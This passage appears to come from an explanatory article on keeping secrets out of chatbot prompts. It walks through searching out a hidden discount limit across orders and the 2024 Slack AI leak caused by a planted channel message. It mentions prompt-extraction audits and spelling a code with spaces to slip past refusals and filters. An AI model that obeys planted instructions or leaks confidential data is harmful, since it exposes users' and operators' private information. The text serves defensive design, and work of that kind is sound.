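Suppose the server allows three checks per order. After two refusals and an approval for 12 percent, the customer knows only that the limit is between 12 and 24. But if a second order allows three more checks, the customer can ask for 18, 21 and 19 and finish the search. To prevent this, Larkfield would have to count checks per customer over a long period, and customers could still share their results. The server could instead draw a new limit for each order from a range such as 12 to 20. Answers about one order would then reveal little about the next, though a determined group could still work out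 the range.

The same restriction protects an access code far better, because each wrong guess rules out one possibility instead of half of them. If the server checks the code K7QX and allows five attempts, a customer who guesses at random has about one chance in 336,000 of finding it.

An operator can also keep users' data apart by having the server give the bot only the records of the customer who has logged in. Nobody can then extract another customer's address from the conversation. Slack's AI assistant had wider access, and in 2024 a message planted in a public channel made it leak data from a victim's private channels. In the PRISM test, too, the secrets entered the shared context because the models could open files that held them. In one of the paper's examples, a debugging assistant reads a production key it doesn't need.

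Some settings, such as instructions about tone or length, have to stay in the prompt because the model must read them to follow them, and a server can't apply them for it. Moving a value to the server also takes programming work and makes the bot less flexible, since it can no longer suggest the largest discount allowed unless the server supplies that figure. These drawbacks are small when the value is a password or a price limit.

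### Why keep refusals at all

Even if the important values are on a server, Larkfield has good reasons to keep a confidentiality instruction for whatever remains in the prompt. The instruction adds a sentence or two, and models usually refuse a blunt request, as they did every time in the digit experiment. Most customers who are curious about a setting will probably stop after a refusal.

Refusals also make extraction slower and more expensive. In the final phase of the NEVAN audit, thousands of conversations led to only one new capture. When an attacker needs hundreds of messages, a detector or a question limit has more chances to stop the attack.

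The risk is that an operator sees the refusals and puts something more valuable in the prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to enforce critical behaviour outside the model, and not to leave decisions with serious consequences to a language model alone.

Combining layers of defence helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a bot states its hidden code in 5% of attempts and a filter misses 10% of the replies that contain it, 0.5% of attempts would succeed, provided the failures are unrelated. But a request to spell the code out with spaces can get past both the refusal and the filter, and the success rate could then be close to 5%.
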